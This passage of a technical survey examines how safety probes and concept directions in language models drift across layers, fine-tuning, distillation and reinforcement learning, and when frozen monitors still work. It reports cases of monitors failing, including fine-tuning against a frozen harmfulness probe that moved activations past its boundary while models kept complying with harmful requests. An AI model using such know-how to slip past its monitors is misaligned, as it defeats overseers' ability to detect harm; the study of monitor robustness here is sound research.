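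To choose an inner product, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female), have perpendicular directions. They call one with this property a causal inner product. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept gives no information about the other. For unembedding vectors γ, this leads to an inner product with matrix M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of their covariance over the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the equivalent whitening transformation.

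Mean-difference directions, however, come from activations, so their causal inner product uses Cov(γ) rather than its inverse. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) therefore multiplies activation differences by Cov(γ)^(1/2). Adding a direction to the final activation raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, and the causal cosine of two directions is the correlation between these effects across the vocabulary.

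This interpretation is exact only for the final activation, but most concept directions come from middle layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that the causal inner product applies to the fixed space of output tokens, not to activations, which change with the input. The empirical evidence for the causal inner product is also mixed. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested 17 models and four language pairs and found that using the unembedding covariance did not measurably improve the matching of representations between languages. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reached similar conclusions about Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors with and without whitening. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of work by Park and others, reports that the predicted perpendicular directions appear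 almost everywhere, including where they should not.

An auditor could still use the causal inner product to compare versions of a model, but has little reason to prefer it. Scaling by the base model's standard deviations handles the known problem of large coordinates and needs far less data than whitening.

### Layers of the same model

A concept's direction also changes between layers of the same model. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 base models, using about 250 pairs of contrasting sentences per concept. At each layer, Henry computed the mean-difference direction and the separation between the classes, which is the distance between their means relative to the spread within them. The layers where this separation dips divide the network into segments, about two per concept on average. The mean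 cosine between the directions at a segment's first and last layers was 0.285. The cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model.

Sampling error explains only a small part of why the cosine is as low as 0.285. In seven models, the split-half agreement averaged 0.970. But Henry measured it at the layer with the greatest separation, and directions at the start of a segment are noisier, so a fair comparison value is probably lower than 0.970. The 0.285 also depends on where the method draws the segment boundaries, since segments with more layers tended to have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53). Henry used the absolute value of the cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged.

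Henry found a mean cosine of 0.828 between the last layer of a segment and the next layer of the network, in the 598 cases where a next layer existed. So comparing neighbouring layers of one unchanged model can give about the same cosine as Tsatsos found between a base model and its distilled successor. The match is only rough, because Henry used raw cosines and different prompts and models.

An auditor can mistakenly compare different layers by choosing the best-scoring layer separately in each model, or by misreading the layer numbering. The widely used Transformers library returns a list of activations that starts with the token embeddings as entry 0, so entry 17 is the output of layer 17 if layers are numbered from one, and of layer 16 if they are numbered from zero. In the Llama and Qwen2 implementations, the library also applies a final normalisation to the last entry only. The best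 layer varies between concepts, as *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found for steering, so the auditor should choose a layer for each concept in the old model and use the same layer in the new one.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats directions at all layers as members of one shared space, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Three of its steering vectors for Gemma-3 12B, from layers between 12 and 41, had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, far above the 0.016 to 0.020 typical of random directions. Yao and colleagues argue instead that having the same number of dimensions isn't enough, and that moving a direction between layers needs an explicit map. The two positions are partly compatible. A high cosine between layers is informative if large coordinates did not produce it, but a low one is normal and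 is not evidence of drift.

Even when two models are compared at the same layer, the cosine depends on which layer is chosen. Nabi compared a base model, layer by layer, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The cosine averaged 0.45 over 28 layers but fell to 0.17 near layer 15. Reporting only one layer or only the average hides this variation.

### Token position

Researchers also differ in which tokens they use. Henry and Nabi use the final token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averages over the last eight. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) averages over the whole prompt, and *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses both the final prompt token and an average over the model's response.

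Averaging over the whole prompt, using only its final token, and averaging over the response can give different directions for the same concept. In the usual one-way transformer, a token's activation can't depend on later words, so a whole-prompt average includes positions that precede any sign of the concept. The final token's activation can draw on the full prompt, but it also reflects which token comes last. With response averages, the old and new models will usually write different answers, so the direction may change because the text changed. Running both models on the same responses avoids this.

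Formatting matters for the same reason. Chat models normally receive prompts with special markers around the user's message, while base models receive plain text. Tsatsos gave every model plain text without a start token, so all models in a family processed identical tokens. This meant the instruction-tuned models ran outside their normal chat format, so their directions may differ from those in actual use.

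### Mean-difference directions and probe weights

Many different weight vectors can classify the same examples equally well, which is a problem if an auditor compares the weight vectors of two logistic-regression probes instead. In the toy example from the first section, the harmful requests were at (4, 5) and (6, 7) and the harmless ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Either coordinate alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an AUC of 1, although their cosine is 0. Real activations usually have more dimensions than there are examples, which leaves far more freedom in the choice of weights.

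Nabi found such a difference inside a single model. The cosine between the mean-difference direction and the probe's weight vector averaged 0.85 across layers, with a minimum of roughly 0.75 near layer 15, where both had an AUC close to 1. In a related result, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that retraining an optimised steering vector with another random seed gave a vector with a low cosine to the first.

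A change of coordinates also affects probe weights differently from mean-difference directions. As Yao and colleagues explain, if a matrix A transforms the activations, a mean-difference direction v becomes Av, but a weight vector w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. For example, if fine-tuning doubles the first coordinate, the direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) and the weights (1, 1) become (0.5, 1), so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8. An auditor should therefore never compare an old mean-difference direction with new probe weights.

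In Tsatsos's four families, the weights of the base model's probe and the distilled model's own probe had average cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 in raw coordinates, lower than the scaled mean-difference cosines in every family. Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model differ, and treats these values as lower bounds on agreement. In Nabi's comparison before and after reinforcement learning, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.445 for probe weights and 0.453 for mean-difference directions. Without measuring how much probes vary within each model, an auditor can't tell how much of a low cosine between weights comes from the fitting.

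### What a reported cosine must specify

Anyone reporting a cosine should give enough detail for another team to repeat the measurement. The report should name both model versions and their common ancestor, the labelled prompts and their formatting, the token position or average, and the layer, including how layers are numbered and which model was used to choose the layer. It should state whether the vectors are mean differences or probe weights, and whether the cosine is signed or absolute. If the coordinates are scaled or whitened, it should name the model and prompts that supplied the standard deviations or covariance, and any correction to the matrix. An average over layers or folds should come with its range. Varshney also recommends giving κ beside the cosine, or at least the number of examples and dimensions, so that readers can calculate the sampling error.

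## What rotation, translation and loss each do to the measurements

An auditor can't tell from a cosine alone, however well documented, what changed inside the model. A cosine of 0.5 can mean that a concept's direction has rotated but the concept is as easy to read as before, or that the concept has become much harder to read. A cosine of 1 can occur even when a monitor misses half of all harmful requests. To tell these cases apart, the auditor also needs the frozen probe's AUC, a fresh probe's AUC, and the share of prompts that the frozen probe flags at its old threshold.

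The effects are easiest to calculate when the classes are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction and the data is unlimited. With real samples, sampling error can lower the agreement further.

### Separation, AUC and the cos θ rule

Suppose a probe's scores in each class are Gaussian with standard deviation s. The separation d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two class means divided by s. If the classes are round and the probe points along the true direction, d′ equals the class distance ρ from the sampling-error formula.

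The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example is Gaussian with mean d′s. Its variance is s² + s² = 2s², so its standard deviation is s√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A separation of 3 gives Φ(2.12) = 0.983.

Now suppose that the later model has the same separation, but the concept's direction has turned by an angle θ. Let w be the reference direction, which has length one and serves as the frozen probe, and let m be the vector between the new class means. The probe registers only the part of m that lies along w, and the length of that part is the length of m times cos θ. The spread of the scores is still s, because a round cloud has the same spread in every direction. So

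d′ of the frozen probe = d′ × cos θ.

Tsatsos uses this rule as a reference for judging how well real probes transfer. With d′ = 3, a 30° rotation leaves the frozen probe with a separation of 2.60 and an AUC of 0.967. A 60° rotation leaves it with 1.5 and 0.856, and at 90° it performs at chance. A new probe fitted after the rotation uses the concept's new direction and has an AUC of 0.983 at every angle.

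When the classes are far apart, a large loss of separation can leave the AUC almost unchanged. If the separation d′ falls from 10 to 5, the AUC falls only from 1.0000 to 0.9998. Tsatsos therefore converts each AUC back into a separation, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC), before calculating what share of it a transferred probe has kept. The conversion fails for a measured AUC of exactly 1, which corresponds to no finite separation.

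### Five changes compared

The five changes in the table all start from the same setup, with the harmful and harmless classes three standard deviations apart and the probe's threshold halfway between them.

| Change in the later model | Agreement | Frozen-probe AUC | Fresh-probe AUC | Flagged at the old threshold (harmful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 93% / 7% |
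| The whole space rotates at random | near 0 | near 0.5 | 0.983 | unpredictable |
| The concept alone turns by 30° | 0.87 | 0.967 | 0.983 | 90% / 10% |
| The concept alone turns by 60° | 0.50 | 0.856 | 0.983 | 77% / 23% |
| Both classes move 1.5 standard deviations towards the harmless side | 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 50% / 0.1% |
| The separation shrinks from 3 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.638 | 0.638 | 60% / 40% |
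| The concept spreads over four directions | 0.50 | 0.621 | 0.856 | 28% / 7% |

A **rotation of the whole space** preserves the distances and angles between activations, so a newly fitted probe works as well as before. It also turns the directions for unrelated concepts, which distinguishes it from a change in one concept. The old threshold usually fails because a rotation about the origin also moves the midpoint between the classes. If that midpoint lies 20 standard deviations from the origin, a 30° rotation can move it by 2 × 20 × sin 15° = 10.4 standard deviations. Even if only a third of this movement lies along the probe's direction, nearly all prompts end up on the same side of the threshold.

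**Rotation of one concept.** The difference between the class means turns while the rest of the space stays in place. The table assumes that the midpoint also stays in place, so the old threshold is still the best one for the frozen probe, although the probe makes more errors. Nabi's comparison before and after reinforcement learning is a real example of rotation without loss, though not of one concept alone. Agreement averaged 0.45, but fresh probes still reached an AUC of 1.00.

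Agreement can also fall while the concept becomes easier to read. If the difference between the class means changes from (3, 0) to (3, 3) and the spread stays at 1 in both coordinates, agreement falls to 0.71. The frozen probe still has a separation of 3, because it reads only the first coordinate, which hasn't changed. A fresh probe uses both coordinates and has a separation of 4.24, which raises its AUC to 0.999.

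**Translation.** Adding the same vector t to every activation adds w·t to every score. This leaves the agreement and the AUC unchanged but can move a whole class across the threshold. Resetting the threshold corrects this without changing the probe direction. Most translations have little effect on any particular probe. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 10 standard deviations in a random direction typically moves the probe's scores by 10/64, or about 0.16 standard deviations.

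Shifts of this general kind occur in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking, with the models they came from. The comparison used activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. The average change in activation at each position carried information about the training topic, and adding it to activations during generation made the model write text resembling its training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the shift. The experiments did not test how far such shifts move a safety probe's scores.

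Training can also move activations along a probe's own direction. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning models to lower a frozen harmfulness probe's score moved their activations across the probe's boundary. The models kept complying with harmful requests, however, and newly trained probes could still detect the harmfulness.

When the class means move closer together along the same line, the cosine between the old and new probe directions stays at 1, but both probes lose accuracy equally. The cosine doesn't reflect this loss because it doesn't depend on the distance between the means. An auditor who also stores the unnormalized mean-difference vector can see that distance fall, but has to compare it with the spread within the classes, because shrinking all activations by the same factor reduces the distance without reducing the separation.

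The effect on the threshold depends on which class moves. The table assumes that both move towards the midpoint. If only the harmful class moves, towards the harmless one, the probe flags only 16% of harmful prompts. It still flags 7% of harmless ones, so an operator who monitors only false alarms would not notice the change.

**Spread over several directions.** Suppose all harmful prompts originally differed from harmless ones by three standard deviations along one direction. In the later model, four equally common types of harmful prompt each differ from harmless ones by three standard deviations along a separate direction. The four directions are perpendicular to each other, and one is the old direction. The new mean-difference direction makes the same angle with all four, so its cosine with the old direction is 1/√4 = 0.5. The frozen probe still detects one type but performs at chance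 on the other three, so its AUC is (0.983 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.621.

The best single linear probe points along the diagonal and captures half of each type's shift, so its AUC is 0.856. But each type is still as far from the harmless prompts as before, and a detector that scores prompts along each of the four directions and takes the highest score would reach an AUC of 0.953. A fall in the fresh probe's AUC can therefore overstate the loss. If every harmful prompt had instead shifted equally along all four directions, the result would be a 60° rotation, and a fresh linear probe would lose nothing.

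*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives an example of information that linear probes mostly miss. On a task that depended on agreement between tokens, a simple quadratic probe's AUC was 0.168 to 0.200 higher than a linear probe's across several sizes of the Pythia language model.

A fresh probe can also overstate what survives. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) used fresh probes to test whether image classifiers had forgotten a class of images after unlearning. For comparison, it also probed a model retrained without that class. The probe still recognised 45.1% of the class's images, because the retrained model's general visual features were enough to identify them. One unlearning method came close to this level, at 54.2%, but the probe's accuracy on the classes the model was meant to keep was only 23.9%, so the method had damaged the whole representation.

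### Classes with unequal spread

The cos θ rule needs a correction when activations vary more in some directions than in others. Let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the covariance matrices of the two classes in the later model. The frozen probe's mean scores differ by wᵀm, and its scores have variance wᵀΣ₊w in one class and wᵀΣ₋w in the other. If the scores are Gaussian,

AUC = Φ(wᵀm / √(wᵀΣ₊w + wᵀΣ₋w)).

If both classes have the same covariance Σ, the frozen probe's separation is wᵀm / √(wᵀΣw), and the best possible linear probe's is √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m). If the variance is also equal in every direction, the ratio of the first to the second is again cos θ.

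How much a rotation lowers a frozen probe's AUC depends on the shape of the classes. In a two-dimensional example, the old model's class means are 3 apart along the first coordinate, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 along that coordinate and 0.1 along the second. Both classes then rotate together by 60° around the midpoint between their means. Along the old direction, the distance between the means falls to 3 × cos 60° = 1.5, and the variance within each class falls to 1² × cos² 60° + 0.1² × sin² 60° = 0.2575, which is a standard deviation of 0.507. The frozen probe's separation is therefore 1.5/0.507 = 2.96, and its AUC is 0.982. If the classes had been round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the AUC would have been 0.856.

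The frozen probe loses so little separation because its score picks up almost no new variation from the second coordinate, so the spread shrinks by nearly the same factor as the distance between the means. This happens only if the clouds rotate with the difference between their means. If only the means moved and the spread along the old direction stayed at 1, the separation would fall to 1.5 no matter how little the second coordinate varied.

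Rotation into a direction with large variation has the opposite effect. If the spread along the second coordinate is 3 instead of 0.1, a rigid rotation of 30° reduces the frozen probe's separation to 1.5. In all of these examples, a fresh probe that allows for the covariance still reaches an AUC of 0.983. The angle alone therefore can't predict how much separation a frozen probe loses. Tsatsos suggests that probes transferred to distilled models may have kept more of their separation than cos θ predicted because the rotation barely affected the probe's score.

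### Aligning two models with a fitted rotation

To test whether the whole space has rotated, an auditor can calculate the rotation that best maps the new activations onto the old ones. The auditor runs the same n prompts through both models and subtracts each model's mean activation from its activations. The resulting old activations form the rows of a matrix X, and the new ones form the rows of Y. The auditor then finds the orthogonal matrix R, a rotation possibly combined with a reflection, that minimizes the sum of squared differences between YR and X. This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

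The solution uses the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation. If YᵀX = USVᵀ is that decomposition, then R = UVᵀ. This leaves out the stretch S, so R preserves lengths and angles.

Alignment removes a pure rotation of the whole space, so the agreement returns to 1 and the frozen probe works again. If the auditor also adds back the old model's mean activation, this removes a common translation and makes the old threshold valid again. Alignment can't undo a reduced separation, because R can't move points further apart. It also doesn't remove a rotation of one concept if the auditor fitted R on ordinary text in which that concept accounts for little of the variation.

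Fitting R on the concept's own labelled prompts can remove the change the auditor is looking for. The difference between the classes may be one of the largest patterns in such data, so the fitted rotation can align the new difference with the old one even if nothing else in the space has moved.

The fitted rotation can also hide a complete loss when there are far fewer prompts than dimensions. Suppose the new model no longer represents the concept, and its activations on 100 prompts are random noise in 4,096 dimensions. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can roughly align them with the old activations. The aligned mean difference then has a cosine close to 1 with the reference direction, and the frozen probe separates the 100 prompts almost perfectly. On prompts not used to fit the rotation, the probe's accuracy is at chance.

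In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, then used an earlier task's training images to fit a more flexible map, a general linear one, from the later activations back to the earlier ones. On held-out test images, the map restored many features that seemed to have vanished, and with one training method almost none remained missing. Testing on held-out images rules out the kind of overfitting in the noise example. But a general linear map can stretch directions as well as rotate them, so the result is closer to a fresh probe's success than to evidence of a pure rotation. The paper's definition of "decodable" is also broad, since it includes any feature that a classifier detects with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above zero.

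The mismatch left after alignment is a poor alarm by itself because it adds up every small change in the space, including changes unrelated to the concept. When *The Geometric Canary* tested models with small modifications to their weights, a Procrustes-based alarm went off in 38.7% of cases where task accuracy had fallen by less than 1%.

### Harm to the monitor and harm to the model

A change can disable an outside monitor without changing the model's outputs, as in the earlier example of a rotated residual stream. Training can adapt the model's later layers to changes in earlier ones, but it doesn't update a frozen probe.

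Lee and Kondor prove a version of this for the last layer. Suppose two models give the same output scores for every input, their final activations span the whole space, and their output matrices have full rank. Then an invertible linear map, which may rotate and stretch the space, takes one model's final activations to the other's. If the output scores include adjustable offsets, the activations can also differ by a translation that the offsets cancel. Such differences can make a probe from the first model useless on the second, although no user could tell the two models apart.

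Fine-tuning can adjust the later layers along with the earlier ones, whereas the simplest quantization rounds the weights without retraining. A rotation after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence of harm to the model than the same rotation after rounding.

The monitor can also miss harm to the model. Later layers may depend on information in directions that a set of probes cannot detect, which Lee and Kondor call the probe-invisible subspace. Later layers may also stop using the concept even though it remains readable, in which case neither a frozen nor a fresh probe detects the problem.

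*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been modified to remove refusals and complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning this model against probes that were refitted throughout training made it much less harmful but hardly changed how well fresh probes could detect harmfulness. A fresh probe had an AUC of 0.89 before the fine-tuning, and fresh probes had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 afterwards.

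### A claim that one degree of drift ruins a classifier

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a probe that is far more sensitive to angular drift than the cos θ rule allows. They trained a logistic-regression probe to recognise toxic comments from Qwen models' last-token activations, each scaled to length one. They then simulated model updates by adding random noise to the test activations and rescaling them to length one, rather than comparing real versions of a model. According to their abstract, noise with σ = 0.02, "corresponding to ≈ 1° angular drift", reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50.

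The 1° figure comes from taking 0.02 as the total length of the noise vector, which for an activation of length one gives an angle of arctan 0.02, or 1.1°. But the formulas in the paper's appendix give the noise a standard deviation of 0.02 in every coordinate, and the activations have 896 or 1,024 coordinates. The typical length of the noise vector is therefore 0.02 × √896 = 0.60 or 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64. Noise of that length turns a typical activation by 31° to 33°.

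This angle is also not a rotation of the concept, because Sahoo and colleagues drew separate noise for each comment. The noise largely averages out of the class means and leaves the mean-difference direction almost unchanged. It mainly widens both classes, which reduces their separation. They did not report results for a fresh probe, which might also have lost accuracy.

Their explanation does not account for the collapse either. They estimate that the probe's squared signal is 2.79 times the squared noise, and place the point of failure near 3. For a score of 1, that ratio implies noise with a standard deviation of 0.60, which would flip only about 5% of predictions, far too few to reduce the probe to guessing.

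The paper also tests a common shift in one fixed direction and a rotation of the whole space. At σ = 0.02, the shift turns activations by only about 1° and the rotation by about 2°. A common shift should leave the AUC almost unchanged, apart from a small effect of the rescaling. Yet the paper reports AUCs of roughly 0.46 to 0.52 for all three types of drift at their largest magnitudes. The published formulas don't explain this result for the common shift.

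If each class has the same spread in every direction, a true 1° rotation would lower an AUC of 0.85 by less than 0.0001. The loss could be larger if the rotation brings a coordinate with a very large spread into the probe's score. If that coordinate's spread were 100 times the spread along the probe's direction, a rigid 1° rotation would cut a separation of 3 to about 1.5. But Tsatsos found little loss of AUC in real successor models whose safety directions had turned by 17° to 35°.

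Sahoo and colleagues found that when the probe failed, its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Random noise can push a score well past the threshold, so the probe may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. High average confidence therefore doesn't show that a frozen probe still works, and an operator needs labelled examples from the new model to check.

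## Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

Further training can rotate a concept's direction by a large angle even when a probe fitted before that training still works. Tsatsos measured both the angle and the probe's accuracy in the same models, so they can be compared directly.

### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos started from four base models, which were trained only to predict text, and studied two models derived from each. One was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. The other was an instruction-tuned model, which the base model's developer trained to follow users' requests in a chat.

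The frozen probe was a logistic regression, applied to both successors at the same layer. The safe prompts in XSTest deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each combining safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a person. The probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, so the test always used a kind of wording absent from the training data. For a second test, Tsatsos trained the probe on all of XSTest and applied it to OR-Bench, a collection by other authors that has 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

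The table gives the rotation of the mean-difference direction between unsafe and safe prompts, the AUC of the frozen and fresh probes on XSTest, and the change in the frozen probe's AUC on OR-Bench.

| Base model and successor | Rotation | Old probe, base model | Frozen probe, successor | Fresh probe, successor | Change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
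| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
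| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The directions rotated at every layer of every network. Tsatsos also tried the base model's mean-difference direction as the frozen probe, and its AUC fell by at most 0.030 at any layer.

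These results don't prove that nothing was lost. For the distilled models, the 95% intervals on XSTest extend down to losses of between 0.006 and 0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because the eight training sets overlap. An average can also hide a failure on one kind of prompt. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer per family, the distilled Llama model lost 0.019 on average, but 0.125 on the prompts about historical events. (The paper's text puts the largest fixed-layer loss for distilled models at 0.013, but its own table lists the 0.019.)

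### Separation kept by the frozen probe

A frozen probe's AUC can rise even though the probe misses part of the signal, if the new model separates the classes better than the old one. Fresh probes on all eight successors scored higher than the original probe on the base model. The frozen probe's AUC rose from 0.899 on the base Qwen2.5-14B to 0.926 on the instruction-tuned version, where a fresh probe reached 0.951. These AUCs correspond to separations of 1.80, 2.05 and 2.34, so the frozen probe captured about 87% of the separation that the fresh probe found. On OR-Bench, the frozen probe gained 0.053 on the same instruction-tuned model and a fresh probe gained 0.113.

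Tsatsos calculated this share for each successor and compared it with cos θ, the share that would remain after a rotation by θ if each class were spread equally in all directions.

| Base model | Distilled: share kept | Distilled: cos θ | Instruction-tuned: share kept | Instruction-tuned: cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
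| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

In the distilled models, the frozen probe kept more than cos θ in all four families, by 6 to 16 percentage points. That would happen if part of the rotation went into directions the probe doesn't measure, but the evidence is weak. Only the difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an interval that excludes zero. The test across families gives p = 0.035 but uses only four numbers, and Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory. In the instruction-tuned models, the frozen probe kept more than cos θ in two families and less in the other two.

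On XSTest, the frozen probe tended to do worse on successors whose direction had rotated further, with a correlation of −0.78 between the rotation and the change in AUC across the eight models. This doesn't clearly support Tsatsos's further conclusion that the size of the rotation doesn't predict the change in AUC. On OR-Bench the correlation is only −0.37. One likely reason for the stronger correlation on XSTest is that instruction tuning usually rotated the direction less than distillation and also made the classes easier to separate, with an average fresh-probe gain of 0.032 against 0.019 for distillation.

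The share of separation kept adjusts for this difference, and its correlation with the angle is −0.05, which supports the conclusion only weakly. Over the range of angles in the study, cos θ varies only from 0.82 to 0.96, and the intervals around the individual shares are ±0.08 to ±0.19, so a relation as weak as the one cos θ predicts could easily go unnoticed.

### Control directions

Interpreting a turn of 30° requires knowing whether other directions turned as well, so Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels covered every way of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three marked prompts that begin with "How", prompts with a capital letter on any word but the first, and prompts of above-median length.

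Distillation turned the control directions about as far as the safety direction. In three families the safety direction turned slightly more than the directions from all 35 group divisions, and in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family it turned slightly less than all of them, by margins of about 0.01 in the cosine. The prompt-length direction turned further than the safety direction in every family. Correcting for sampling error with 200 random splits of the prompts changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

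The 35 divisions are not fully independent, because all of them are differences between weighted averages of the same eight group means and so lie in a space of at most seven dimensions. They also come from prompts written for one test suite. They still show that a 30° turn in these models isn't specific to safety. An auditor who measured only the safety direction could easily have reported a change in how the model represents harm, even though distillation had moved many directions by similar amounts.

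Either a mild rotation of the whole space or many separate changes would explain these results. Fitting a rotation on ordinary text and testing it on held-out prompts could help tell them apart, but Tsatsos did not do this. The controls also cover only the distilled models, so there is no comparable baseline for judging whether an angle of 17° to 34° is unusual under instruction tuning.

### How far the transfer results reach

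Both versions of a model receive the same words, so a probe may transfer well simply because it relies on vocabulary. To test for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, far below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The margin for Llama-3.1-8B on OR-Bench was only 0.03, so its successful transfer there is weak evidence that the probe detects a representation of harm beyond the wording.

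AUC also doesn't measure how a probe performs at a particular threshold. At its default threshold, the probe wrongly flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones.

All four families start from Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 models, and all four distilled models come from one recipe. Tsatsos loaded the 32-billion-parameter models in 4-bit precision, read one layer at a time, and did not measure how the models responded to harmful requests. Results for other tools are similar, with exceptions. Tsatsos cites Kissane and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into a large dictionary of features) on base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. In Mistral-7B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 98.85% of its performance at predicting text, compared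 with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. But in Gemma v1 2B, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

### Truth and refusal

How far a direction moves depends on the concept as well as the training. Du and colleagues compared directions in base models and their post-trained versions. They found that truth directions stayed very similar, and that those taken from one version still worked for steering the other. Refusal directions differed more, and those from the base model had limited effect in the post-trained one.

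A plausible reason is that a base model already has to distinguish true from false statements to predict text well, while post-training teaches it when to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, found that how a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

The safety direction that Tsatsos measured separates harmful from harmless requests and shouldn't be read as a refusal direction. Tsatsos used it to score the tokens in the model's vocabulary. In the two larger Qwen families, the tokens most associated with unsafe prompts included "anonymous", both before and after distillation, and typical refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" did not appear. The other two families gave only unreadable word fragments, and Tsatsos gives this indirect method no weight in the conclusions. Still, the Qwen result suggests that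 the direction follows the content of the requests, which post-training has less reason to change than the model's response to them.

### Changes in how the model uses a representation

A concept can remain readable while post-training changes the model's answers about it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this with six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each model judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts, which were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Each type of text included human originals and AI-written counterparts.

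Laubrock compared models' answers with fresh probes on their activations, using the separation d′ for both. For the answers, d′ came from the difference between the log-probabilities of "AI" and "human", so it didn't depend on which answer a model preferred overall. The probes read the last prompt token, two thirds of the way through the network. The probes' median d′ across models was 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The answers' d′ was often near zero or negative. A negative value means the model favoured "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts.

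Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34 across the six models (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). It fell in 14 of 18 comparisons with identical prompts, but individual results depended heavily on wording. When Laubrock repeated the comparisons with two other prompts, only 8 of the 18 showed a decrease with all three.

Three of the base models, OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B, have published checkpoints from after each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the d′ of OLMo 2's answers fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers. It was −0.46 after training on human or AI preferences and −0.44 after the final reinforcement-learning stage. The d′ for Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed near zero. Most of the other stage-by-stage results followed this pattern,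 although for one version of OLMo 3, d′ on the chat messages fell only during the preference stage.

Laubrock used activation patching to find where in the prompt the change lay. This method runs one version of a model on a prompt and replaces its activations at chosen tokens in one layer with those of another version. If the answer changes to match the other version's, the replaced activations carry the difference. From the middle layers onwards, patching the tokens after the text (the question and the cue for the answer) transferred the change between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but patching the text tokens did not. In earlier layers, the text tokens contributed in one of the two models.

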